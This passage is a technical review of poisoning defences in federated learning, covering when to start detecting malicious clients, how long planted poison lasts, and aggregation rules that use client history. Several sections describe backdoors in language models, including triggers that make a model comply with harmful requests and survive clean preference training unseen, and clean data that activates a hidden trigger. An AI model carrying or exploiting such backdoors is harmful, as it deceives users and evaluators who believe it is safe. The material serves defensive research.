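Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, proposed a monitoring period during which the server observes clients but does not yet exclude any. Their detector tests each client's local model on a small validation set held by the server and removes clients whose error does not improve from round to round. They trained one classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, each with ten clients, and started the detector immediately, after 10 rounds or after 40 rounds.

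They simulated three patterns of attack. In the static attack, a fixed group of clients attacked throughout. In the pretence attack, the group behaved well for a fixed number of rounds before attacking. In the randomised attack, compromised clients switched between good and bad behaviour with a certain probability. The table gives the MNIST model's percentage accuracy at round 58; some figures are derived from differences the paper reports.

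| Attack | No detection | Detection from the start | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 75 | 72 | 82 | 78 |
| Pretence | 89 | 96 | 97 | 90 |
| Randomised | 15 | 22 | 36 | 22 |

A delay of ten rounds gave the best result in all three cases. Against the static attack, detection from the start was slightly worse than no detection. On CIFAR-10, waiting ten rounds instead of starting at once improved the result by 13 percentage points under the static attack and 8 under the pretence attack, but did not improve it under the randomised one. Waiting 40 rounds instead of ten lowered the result by 10 points under the static attack and 3 under the randomised one, but raised it by 2 under the pretence attack, in which the attackers behave well for part of the wait.

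Al Mallah and colleagues conclude that in most cases delaying detection reduces both false positives (honest clients flagged) and false negatives (attackers missed). They measured precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious clients that are flagged. Under the static attack on MNIST, precision was nearly always higher than recall when detection began at once, and recall was nearly always higher when it began after ten rounds. Precision exceeds recall exactly when false negatives outnumber false positives, so immediate detection mostly erred by missing attackers. If erratic honest updates were the main problem, one would expect more false positives instead. The gain from waiting seems to have come largely from catching more attackers.

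The simulated attack was also very crude. Malicious clients sent a random number with a standard deviation of two million for every weight. For the MNIST model, which has 25,450 weights by the paper's count, such an update has a length of about 320 million, and the simplest length check would catch it in any round. Averaging even one of these updates with nine honest ones should reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, so it is hard to see how the undefended model kept an accuracy of 75% or 89%. Each client also held a copy of the whole training set, so honest updates were far more alike than they would be with non-IID data, where early false alarms are most likely.

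These experiments give some evidence that the starting time matters, but they don't establish how long another server should wait before starting detection. The paper's formula for the delay takes the smallest of three quantities, which depend on the training task, the attack and the defence. The paper does not explain how to calculate any of them, and a server would rarely know the attack in advance. Until detection starts, the server also combines the attackers' updates with the rest, which is harmless only if the effect of early poisoning fades. BaFFLe also starts late and has the same problem.

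Some newer tests avoid the problem by delaying the attack as well. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) monitors the losses that clients report. All the clients looked stable during its warm-up phase, which suggests that reported losses can vary less than update lengths. However, the malicious client began to falsify its losses only after that phase, so the experiment did not test an attack from the first round.

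### When honest and malicious updates look alike

As a model converges, its updates shrink, and malicious ones can become hard to distinguish from honest ones. Che and colleagues call this late-stage failure. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which had relabelled dogs as cats. Multi-Krum's protection collapsed after about 20 rounds. Averaged over rounds 21 to 50, the attack succeeded 42.0% of the time against Multi-Krum and 47.1% with no defence. The median (34.8%) and the trimmed mean (37.8%) helped more, while FLTrust (50.8%) did worse than no defence.

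Che and colleagues explain the collapse by treating late honest updates as random noise around zero. If the noise has a typical size of σ in each of d weights, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². An attacker's update of the same length, σ√d, in an unrelated direction is about as far from each honest update, so Krum's distance scores no longer favour the honest ones. Checks on direction also fail, because the average of the honest updates is itself close to noise, and about half the honest clients may appear to point the wrong way.

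Small updates alone would not cause this, because Krum would rank the updates exactly as before if they all shrank by the same factor. The argument also requires that noise dominates the honest updates and that the attackers deliberately keep theirs equally short. The measured success rates should be read with some caution, since a model with about 60% overall accuracy will mistake some dogs for cats even without an attack.

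Honest updates do not always vanish, either. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) followed two clients for 1,000 rounds on MNIST. When their data were compatible, their updates shrank along with the average update. When the data conflicted, the average still went to zero, but the longer of the two updates stopped shrinking and even grew. The global model had reached a compromise, with the clients' updates pulling it in opposite directions. An attacker among such clients would not need to send short updates, because the honest ones remain long and far apart.

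Secure-CHG, the defence that Che and colleagues propose, changes its method during training. Early on, it filters updates by direction and by patterns in the network's last layer. Once the loss stops falling quickly, it switches to a score that combines each client's last-layer gradient with the client's training loss, on the theory that poisoned examples remain hard to fit. Secure-CHG reduced the attack's success rate to 18.8%, compared with 33.1% for the early filters alone and 67.3% for the score alone. The score did worse alone because attackers built up good scores in the unfiltered early rounds. The server must trust the training loss that each client reports, and a malicious client could report a low one.

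### Starting from a pre-trained model

Most fine-tuning of language models starts from a model that someone has already trained on other data, so the most turbulent phase is over before the first federated round. Nguyen and colleagues compared pre-trained and random starts on two image tasks and two text tasks. To measure disagreement between clients they used gradient diversity:

Σ‖Δ_i‖² / ‖ΣΔ_i‖²

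Here Δ_i is client i's update. The diversity is 1/n for n identical updates and 1 for updates at right angles to each other. On CIFAR-10, pre-training significantly lowered the diversity. It also made the combined updates of successive rounds point in more similar directions at the beginning of training.

The loss surface was also less sharply curved with pre-trained weights, so the gradient changes less as the weights move. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature at the start was 662 with pre-trained weights and 4,843 with random ones, but the gap was much smaller on text from Stack Overflow (151 against 185). The starting loss is a poor predictor of these differences. One pre-trained CIFAR-10 model began with a higher loss than its randomly initialised counterpart (2.71 against 1.90) because it had yet to learn the new task.

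Nguyen and colleagues did not test attacks, but their results suggest that a detector could start sooner when training begins from a pre-trained model, because honest updates are closer together and change less from round to round. The server must then trust whoever supplied the pre-trained model. Attackers can also adapt by sending small updates from the start. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume such attackers in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, where they keep their weights close to the current global model to avoid detection.

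The clients in Li and colleagues' work fine-tune with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is a multiple of BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a rank of 8 contain about 65,500 between them. The server receives only the updates to B and A, which start untrained.

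*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested defences in this setting by fine-tuning the language model Llama3.1-8B. In one test, the model scored 90.8 on a rule-based safety check when all clients were honest, and 51.7 when 30% of them trained on harmful data and the server used plain averaging. Multi-Krum raised the score only to 60.2, and the trimmed mean left it at 51.5. Both defences compare updates with one another, which helped little here even though the model was pre-trained.

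Tao and colleagues did much better with a probe, a simple classifier trained beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious LoRA updates. Its three versions scored between 84.4 and 91.9 in the same test. Using the probe means trusting that real attacks will resemble its training examples. It also becomes less reliable as the model changes, so two of the versions assess clients only in the early rounds and then freeze each client's weight in the average. This is the opposite of Al Mallah and colleagues' advice to wait, and a client that behaves well until the freeze can attack afterwards at full weight. The third version avoids the freeze by having each client train a separate set of LoRA matrices that never joins the global model, but the server must trust the client to train them on the same data as its real update.

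## Does poison planted in the early rounds last?

Delaying detection is safe only if later honest training removes the early attackers' influence. Small networks that start from random weights often recover once the attackers stop. However, some backdoors survive for many rounds, and a backdoor in a language model can return after it has stopped working.

### Evidence that young models forget

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in the training of their word predictor, attacking in a single round each time. The backdoor was meant to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, while those planted after round 1,000, a tenth of the way through, tended to last a long time.

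Their explanation is that clients first learn patterns they all share, such as frequent words. Early updates therefore add up to a large change, which overwrites the weights that encode the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they largely cancel out and disturb those weights less. This fits Charles and colleagues' finding that honest updates point in the most similar directions at the start of training.

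Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied cruder attackers, who only changed labels. The training data was divided evenly among 50 clients, and five clients took part in each round. Five of the 50 clients were malicious and relabelled one class of images, for example from dog to cat. The classifiers trained for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 or on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). The malicious clients took part either only before round 75 or only from round 75 on, when accuracy was improving more slowly. Tolpegin and colleagues measured recall for the attacked class, the share of its images that the model labelled correctly.

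When the attacks stopped at round 75, recall recovered quickly and ended at roughly the level of an unattacked model. In rare cases, a CIFAR-10 model needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach that level. Attacks that began at round 75 could lower the final model's recall, by about 10 points in one CIFAR-10 experiment. But recall jumped back as soon as a round included fewer malicious clients, even straight after a severe drop. The result depended mainly on which clients took part in the last few rounds. The table gives the final recall, in per cent.

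| Dataset | Relabelling | Attacker in the last round | No attacker in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane to bird | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Automobile to truck | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog to cat | 57.5 | 73.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trouser to dress | 84.3 | 96.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Coat to shirt | 51.5 | 89.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8 | 73.2 |

If the server draws five of these 50 clients at random, the last round has about a 42% chance of including at least one attacker. A server that knows some trustworthy clients could avoid much of the damage by reserving the final rounds for them. Tolpegin and colleagues also conclude from the recovery that late detection is still useful, because the server can then expel the attackers and end up with a good model.

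*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Later honest training corrected the effect of poisoning in the first 120 of 200 rounds, whereas poisoning in the last 60 did more harm. The attackers were only 10% of the clients, but they made themselves available so often that each update had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from one of them. Wei and colleagues attribute the recovery to catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old task when it trains on a new one. But they also describe the honest clients' ability to repair the model as weak, since the poison could remain effective for 30 to 50 rounds. The two studies share an author and much of their method, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation.

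### Poison that honest training does not touch

*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that a poisoning attack still affected the global model ten rounds later, even when the server trimmed away 80% of the updates in every round. Each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which five of the ten participants were malicious and tried to make the global model mislabel one particular image with high confidence. The median and the trimmed mean failed to block the attack, which is unsurprising given that half the participants were malicious.

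Sun and colleagues explain this with a formula. Let δ be the difference that past attacks have made to the model's weights. If nobody attacks, each step of honest local training changes it to approximately

new δ = (I − ηH) × old δ

where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix (which leaves δ as it is) and H, as in FedRecover, describes how the gradient changes with the weights. The server then averages the results over the clients. If Hδ is zero, honest clients compute the same gradient with the poison as without it, so their training does nothing to correct it.

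For a model with a single weight, H is a number, the curvature of the loss. In Sun and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments, the learning rate was 0.01 and a client took about 19 steps per round. With an invented curvature of 10, each step would remove a tenth of the remaining poison, leaving 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, after one round and 2% after two. With an invented curvature of 0.01, about 83% would remain after 100 rounds, so poison lasts where the honest clients' loss is nearly flat.

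In one run, Sun and colleagues measured Hδ after each attack. After the first, in round 5, Hδ was 3.56 and the effect faded rapidly. After the next nine, which began in round 11, Hδ was never above 0.07 and the effects generally lasted until the next attack. The earliest poison faded in this model too, but the phase in which poison faded rapidly seems to have ended by round 11. The ten-round delay that worked best for Al Mallah and colleagues would just have fitted into that phase, but the 40-round delay would not. This comparison is loose because it rests on a single early attack and a round involves different amounts of training in different systems.

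When the attackers wanted ten images mislabelled instead of one, the effect usually wore off within five to nine rounds under the same robust rules. Sun and colleagues reason that a larger target requires changing more of the model, and that honest training is more likely to overwrite those changes. Poison was harder to remove when the data were non-IID, because clients that hold only a few classes train only part of the network.

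Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor shows the same mechanism more concretely. About 94% of its weights belong to individual words, and a client changes only the weights of words in its own data. If the trigger sentence is rare, few honest clients change the weights that hold the backdoor. Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner, though even a poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. Attackers can make a backdoor last longer by changing only parts of the model that honest training rarely alters. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate fell after the attack and then rose again with no further attack, so one low measurement does not show that a backdoor has gone.

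In the FL-WBC defence, honest clients add random noise to the weights whose gradients hardly change during local training, where poison is most likely to last. In a test with one target image, the noise brought the model's confidence in the wrong label below 50% within one round on evenly divided data and within five rounds on non-IID data. Accuracy fell by less than 5%. The server does not have to read individual updates, so the method should be compatible with secure aggregation, but the server must trust that enough clients run the modified training program.

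### Can early harm lower accuracy for good?

Research on critical learning periods suggests that early harm can be the most lasting. If data are poor or scarce during this period at the start of training, the network's final accuracy is lower, however long it trains on good data afterwards. *Seizing Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, by Yan, Wang and Li, applied the idea to federated systems. Yan, Wang and colleagues then used it to design *DeFL* (2023), a defence that is strictest at the start of training, when Al Mallah and colleagues would exclude nobody.

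DeFL works as follows in each round:

1. For every client and every layer of the network, it computes the squared length of the gradient times the learning rate. This approximates how much one training step changes the loss.
2. It adds up these figures over the layers, averaging across clients. If the total is at least 5% larger than in the previous round, the round counts as critical.
3. It looks for clients whose figures are outliers. A client is suspect if it is an outlier in every layer. If there is no such client, DeFL lowers the number of layers required until it finds one.
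4. In a critical round, it excludes the suspects completely. In other rounds, it multiplies each client's usual weight in the average by α/(α + β), where α is one plus the number of rounds in which the client looked honest and β is one plus the number in which it looked suspect.

A client that has looked suspect in three of ten rounds has a factor of 8/12, or 0.67, and one that has looked suspect in all ten has 1/12, or 0.08. Early mistakes are thought to be irreparable, so DeFL risks excluding some honest clients at first and becomes more lenient later. Its third step relies on a trust assumption, because the search continues until it finds a suspect. DeFL therefore flags a client in every round, even if all the clients are honest.

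Yan and colleagues tested DeFL with 128 clients over 200 rounds. Four of the 32 participants in each round were malicious. On CIFAR-10, one strong untargeted attack lowered the accuracy of a DeFL-trained model by 7.5 points, compared with 18.3 points under the best competing defence. DeFL detected at least 97% of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged between 1% and 9% of the honest ones.

These results show that the detector works well, but not that early harm is permanent. The attackers were present in every round, and Yan and colleagues report no test in which the attackers left after the critical period. One experiment counts against the idea of permanent harm. When they raised the 5% threshold, DeFL classified fewer rounds as critical, yet the final accuracy did not fall significantly. They attribute this to the client weights, which still limit suspected clients outside the critical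 rounds. That is plausible, but it would mean the special treatment of early rounds added little. The claim of permanent damage therefore rests on the earlier research they cite.

Yan and colleagues' claim can still be reconciled with Tolpegin and colleagues' results, because a mild attack may have no lasting effect where a severe one would. Tolpegin and colleagues' attackers relabelled one class on a tenth of the clients, so most of the early training was sound. Yan and colleagues describe a severely poisoned model, and the research they build on concerns training data that are generally poor or scarce. In a later paper, *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, largely the same team as Yan's argues that attackers gain by varying their effort during training.

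### Clean training can disable a backdoor without removing it

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained language model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and preference training then teaches it to favour the answers people prefer. Preference training can use DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, or PPO, in which a separate reward model learns to score answers and the language model then trains to score well. The data for each stage may come from a different supplier.

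In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during fine-tuning survives a second stage of training. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals, and poisoning 90 of them (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so anyone testing the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

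The picture changed when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO.

| Share of refusal examples poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget between the stages works better than using it all in one. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal percentages do not mean equal numbers of poisoned examples. Poisoned preference data alone also produced most of the effect here.

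The PPO results are better evidence that the first backdoor survived. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, but combined with the fine-tuning poison, it made the attack succeed in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean preference training had "merely deactivated" the backdoor. A developer who checked each stage separately would not have been alarmed by either half of the attack.

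Further clean training can make the removal more thorough. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model went through a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, the poisoned PPO could not revive the backdoor. In contrast, poison added during DPO, and so more recent, carried over into PPO more successfully. Timing matters in language models much as it does in federated training, but an attack success rate of zero does not show how much clean training is enough.

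### Clean data can bring a backdoor out

The argument for forgetting assumes that honest data weaken poison or at worst leave it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding honest data made the poison work. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, in reply to a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

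Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the German rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero when all or none were.

A similar effect appeared in an ordinary image classifier that had already learned to recognise handwritten digits, where clean data spread a backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. The researchers trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, but it made the classifier mistake only 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%, while adding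 the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. The spread therefore depended on which digits the clean images showed.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, and the model tends to connect the hidden trait with the task. Clean lists without the name show that the task alone does not go with the trait, which leaves the name. A simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

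L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

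This matters for defenders who screen data in separate batches, because a batch that has no effect by itself may become harmful when combined with other data. In a federated system, honest clients could unknowingly supply the contrasting examples. But Clarke and colleagues did not test federated training, and they mixed in the clean data from the start rather than later, so their results do not show that later honest training revives old poison. The effect also depended on the training algorithm. In the number-list experiment, it vanished when they trained another model, Gemma-3-4b, with plain gradient descent, the method that clients used in the federated experiments above.

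The evidence on poison from pre-training is similar. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents create a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the models are trained on. A server therefore cannot assume that a small share of poison is harmless.

### When can a server count on forgetting?

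Early poisoning is easiest to recover from when it does general damage, the attackers leave early, and the model started from random weights. Honest training usually repairs the damage. If it didn't, the server would see the problem in ordinary accuracy figures and could start again, losing only a few rounds. Those figures don't reveal a backdoor, and honest training may have almost no effect on a narrow one.

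How long poison lasts depends more on whether the attackers stop participating than on when they start. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with fewer than 1% of the clients could keep the model from unlearning a backdoor. A detector that starts late therefore still has to catch the attackers, because honest training cannot remove poison as fast as they add it.

Starting from a pre-trained model probably shortens or removes the early phase in which backdoors are forgotten. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this forgetting to large updates that point in a common direction while the model is still learning the basics. A pre-trained model has already learned them, so its first federated round may resemble a late round of training from scratch, and a backdoor planted then could last. This is an inference, because none of these federated experiments compared how long the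 same backdoor lasted from both starting points.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. The word predictor had 10 million weights, while Sanderson and colleagues' smallest language model had 1.7 billion. Clean preference training suppressed the backdoor in all their models, but PPO revived it in the larger ones and not in the smallest. Large models may therefore retain more of what clean training appears to erase.

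## What does a defence lose by ignoring earlier rounds?

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and norm clipping use only the current round's updates. A server that relies on one of these rules doesn't have to trust anything from earlier rounds, which is an advantage if attackers may have taken part from the start. But it cannot detect an attacker who does a little harm in every round. A defence that also uses past updates can, provided that the server can identify each client across rounds, though attackers can exploit that history too.

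### How small shifts add up

Each honest client computes its gradient on a small random batch of examples, so honest values scatter around the true one. Suppose their standard deviation for one weight is 1. Dishonest clients that shift their values by 0.5 stay well inside the normal range, since about 62% of honest values lie further than that from the average. A server that uses gradients from only one round cannot reliably identify them.

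Over many rounds, a steady shift adds up faster than random noise. After T rounds the shift has grown by a factor of T, but the noise has grown by a factor of only about √T, because it points in a new direction each round and mostly cancels out. In the earlier five-client example, one attacker moved the median by 0.05. Repeated in the same direction for 1,000 rounds, that shift adds up to 50, while random noise of 0.3 per round in the combined result would typically add up to about 9.5.

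The shift has this effect only if it keeps its direction. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) took an attack that defeats the trimmed mean and reversed its direction in every other round. Training then converged normally. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that an older attack on MNIST did great damage for nearly 1,000 rounds while its direction stayed fairly constant, but the model recovered once the direction began to vary.

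### An error that more training cannot remove

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no memoryless rule can fully prevent this. Their Theorem II covers every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose result stays the same if each round's updates are shuffled among the clients. This includes all memoryless rules, as well as methods that store old updates without recording who sent them.

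The theorem assumes the following:

- At most a share δ of the n clients are dishonest. They are the same clients in every round, and they can see everything the honest clients compute.
- All honest clients draw on the same kind of data. Each sends an independent estimate of the gradient that is right on average and has a variance of at most σ².
- There are enough dishonest clients for the number of rounds t, namely δn ≥ 4(1 + log t).

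For any permutation-invariant method there is then a bowl-shaped training problem, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction, on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the best possible loss by at least

Ω(δσ²/μ)

The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". Neither t nor n appears in the expression, so adding rounds or clients does not reduce this lower bound.

A model with one weight x and a loss of μx²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, shows where the formula comes from. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), attackers who hide in the noise can shift the combined gradient by about σ√δ per round. As they push x away from 0, the honest gradient μx grows until it cancels their shift at x = σ√δ/μ, where the loss is δσ²/(2μ). When μ is smaller, the loss curve is flatter, so the honest clients correct x less and the model ends up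 further from the best answer.

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same collection of numbers. Let σ = μ = 1 and δ = 0.24, with 1,000 clients. In the first situation, every client is honest. In each round, a random 4% or so of them come across rare examples and send x − 5, while the others send x. The average is x − 0.2, so the best value of the weight is 0.2. In the second situation, honest clients always send x, so the best value is 0, but dishonest clients send x − 5 as often as the rare examples led clients to send it in the first. The server is wrong in the first situation if it ignores the x − 5 values, wrong in the second if it counts them, and wrong in both if it compromises.

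A defence could tell the two situations apart if it knew which clients sent the rare values. In the first situation they come from different clients each time, while in the second they always come from the same group of at most 240.

The theorem shows only that each method does badly on at least one problem. Its third condition also requires at least 32 dishonest clients for 1,000 rounds, so the theorem does not apply to a consortium of 25 hospitals training for that long. Experiments with 25 clients nevertheless show the same weakness.

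In principle, honest clients could use larger batches to reduce the noise that attackers can hide in. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, each client would need on the order of a million gradient computations instead of a thousand.

### Averaging each client over time

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is worker momentum ("worker" is another word for client). Instead of its latest gradient g, each client i sends a running average m of its gradients:

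m_i(t) = (1 − β) g_i(t) + β m_i(t − 1)

The average starts at zero, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight earlier rounds get. With β = 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last ten rounds. The server then combines these averages using a robust rule such as the median.

Averaging multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) but leaves a steady shift unchanged. For β = 0.9, this factor is √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23. In the earlier example, the honest standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.23 while the attackers' shift remains 0.5, so the shift goes from half a standard deviation to about 2.2. Fewer than 3% of honest values lie that far from the mean. With β = 0.99, the shift would be about seven standard deviations.

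This protection takes time to develop. In the first round, the running average contains only one gradient, and the shift is still half a standard deviation. By the same arithmetic, the shift reaches 1.5 standard deviations after ten rounds and 1.9 after 20. A larger β eventually protects better but takes longer to do so. It also keeps older gradients in the average, which are most out of date early in training, when the model changes fastest.

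With momentum, the error no longer has a floor. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds falls roughly in line with

√(σ²/T × (1/n + δ))

This goes to zero as T grows, but dishonest clients still slow training down. With 100 clients, 1/n is 0.01. If 10% of them are dishonest, the bracket rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so the same guarantee takes about 11 times as many rounds.

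The averaging has to happen separately for each client. If the server averaged its own combined results over time, the method would still be permutation-invariant and the floor would remain. Özfatura and colleagues cite earlier research that also found that momentum on the clients resists attacks better than momentum on the server.

### Clipping around the previous result

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new rule for combining the clients' averages, because they found that Krum and median-based rules can fail with no attacker present. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. All 16 clients were honest, but with these rules the classifier reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the data made up by the two most common digits. The rules had treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers.

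The new rule, centred clipping, keeps every client but limits how far each can pull. Norm clipping limits an update's length, while centred clipping limits its distance from a centre v:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is what client i sent, and τ is the largest distance from the centre at which x_i still counts in full. The server can repeat the step, using the new v as the centre.

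The five proposals used earlier, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and a dishonest 9.0, show why the centre matters. Let τ = 0.3. If the centre is 0.25, the server counts the honest proposals in full and cuts the dishonest client's pull from 8.75 to 0.3. One step moves the centre to 0.33, close to the honest average of 0.275. If the centre is 5, all five proposals are farther away than τ. The four honest ones each pull the centre down by 0.3 and the dishonest one pulls it up by 0.3, so one step moves it only to 4.82. The centre takes 24 steps to fall below 0.7.

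From the second round on, the server can use the previous round's result as its centre. Honest running averages change slowly, so this is usually close enough for a single step. The first round has no previous result. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that repeated steps work from any starting point if at most 10% of the clients are dishonest:

squared error after l steps ≤ (9.7δ)^l × 3 × (squared error at the start) + 4000δρ²

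Here ρ² bounds the average squared distance between two honest clients' values. With 5% dishonest clients, the first term more than halves at each step. With 10%, it falls by only 3% per step, so halving it takes 23 steps.

The first round may be less of a problem in practice. Zero is a natural centre, and one step is enough if the squared distance from the centre to the honest average is no more than ρ². For honest updates of equal length, this condition holds if their average cosine with one another is below about two-thirds. Researchers measured early cosines of around 0.1 on real tasks. A poor centre is more likely in later rounds, if attackers have corrupted the previous result.

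The guarantee is weak. With 10% dishonest clients, the last term allows an error 20 times as large as ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants, so the theorem shows how the error scales but gives little indication of its actual size.

Their main experiment trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. According to the main text, five were dishonest in three of the attacks and 11 in the fourth, but an appendix gives 11 for all four. Without momentum, every robust rule lost a good deal of accuracy to attacks that persist over many rounds. This included centred clipping, which carries over the combined result from earlier rounds but keeps no record of individual clients. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. Against the two most sophisticated attacks, its accuracy came very close to that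 of training without attackers. These are good results for up to 44% dishonest clients, far above the 10% in the theorem, but the clients all held similar data and took part in every round.

### Why identities have to stay fixed

If different clients can be dishonest in each round, the error floor applies to every method, including those that use earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their defence therefore needs the dishonest clients to stay the same, and suggest registering all participants in advance. Hospitals can do this easily, but federated systems that train on phones usually keep no identifiers, and a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

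Registration does not stop a known client from changing its behaviour. An attacker may break into different machines over time, or a fault may come and go. Dorfman and colleagues simulated this on MNIST with 17 clients, eight of them dishonest, and changed which eight at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, but momentum with β = 0.9 still performed well when it changed every 20 rounds.

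The failure occurs because a client's running average stays contaminated after the client becomes honest. With β = 0.99, 37% of the old contamination remains after 100 rounds, whereas with β = 0.9 only 12% remains after 20. When a new group of clients becomes dishonest, on average about four of the nine honest clients were dishonest just before. About 12 of the 17 running averages then contain poison, so the robust rule no longer has a clean majority.

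Dorfman and colleagues compare how much history several methods depend on. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Method | What it uses | History needed over T rounds | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | Statistics on each client since the start | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | Statistics on each client within a window | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Worker momentum | A running average kept by each client | √T | 100 |
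| DynaBRO | Several gradients per client within one round | log T | 13 |

DynaBRO is their own method. It gets the benefit of very large batches at a fraction of the cost. In each round the server draws a random number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each client computes 2^J gradients at the current model. The server applies a robust rule to the clients' averages over one gradient, over half of the gradients and over all of them, and calls the results ĝ⁰, ĝ^(J−1) and ĝ^J. It then moves the model by

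ĝ⁰ + 2^J (ĝ^J − ĝ^(J−1))

Large values of J are rare but receive proportionally more weight. On average, the result is the same as if every client had used a batch of about T examples, which would leave almost no noise to disguise an attack. The server ignores the correction if it is implausibly large.

This does not contradict the lower bound, which allows each client only one gradient of fixed variance per round. DynaBRO in effect uses memory within each round instead of across rounds, so clients can switch from honest to malicious, or back, between rounds without doing extra harm. It also tolerates switches during a round, as long as they occur in no more than about √T rounds.

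DynaBRO's shorter memory is not always better. In a CIFAR-10 test with 25 clients, each client turned dishonest at random for a fixed number of rounds. When about 9% of clients were dishonest at a time, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. When about a third were dishonest, and sometimes more than half, DynaBRO did much better. Its proofs require all clients to have the same kind of data, so they do not cover most federated systems.

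### Checking whether a client is consistent

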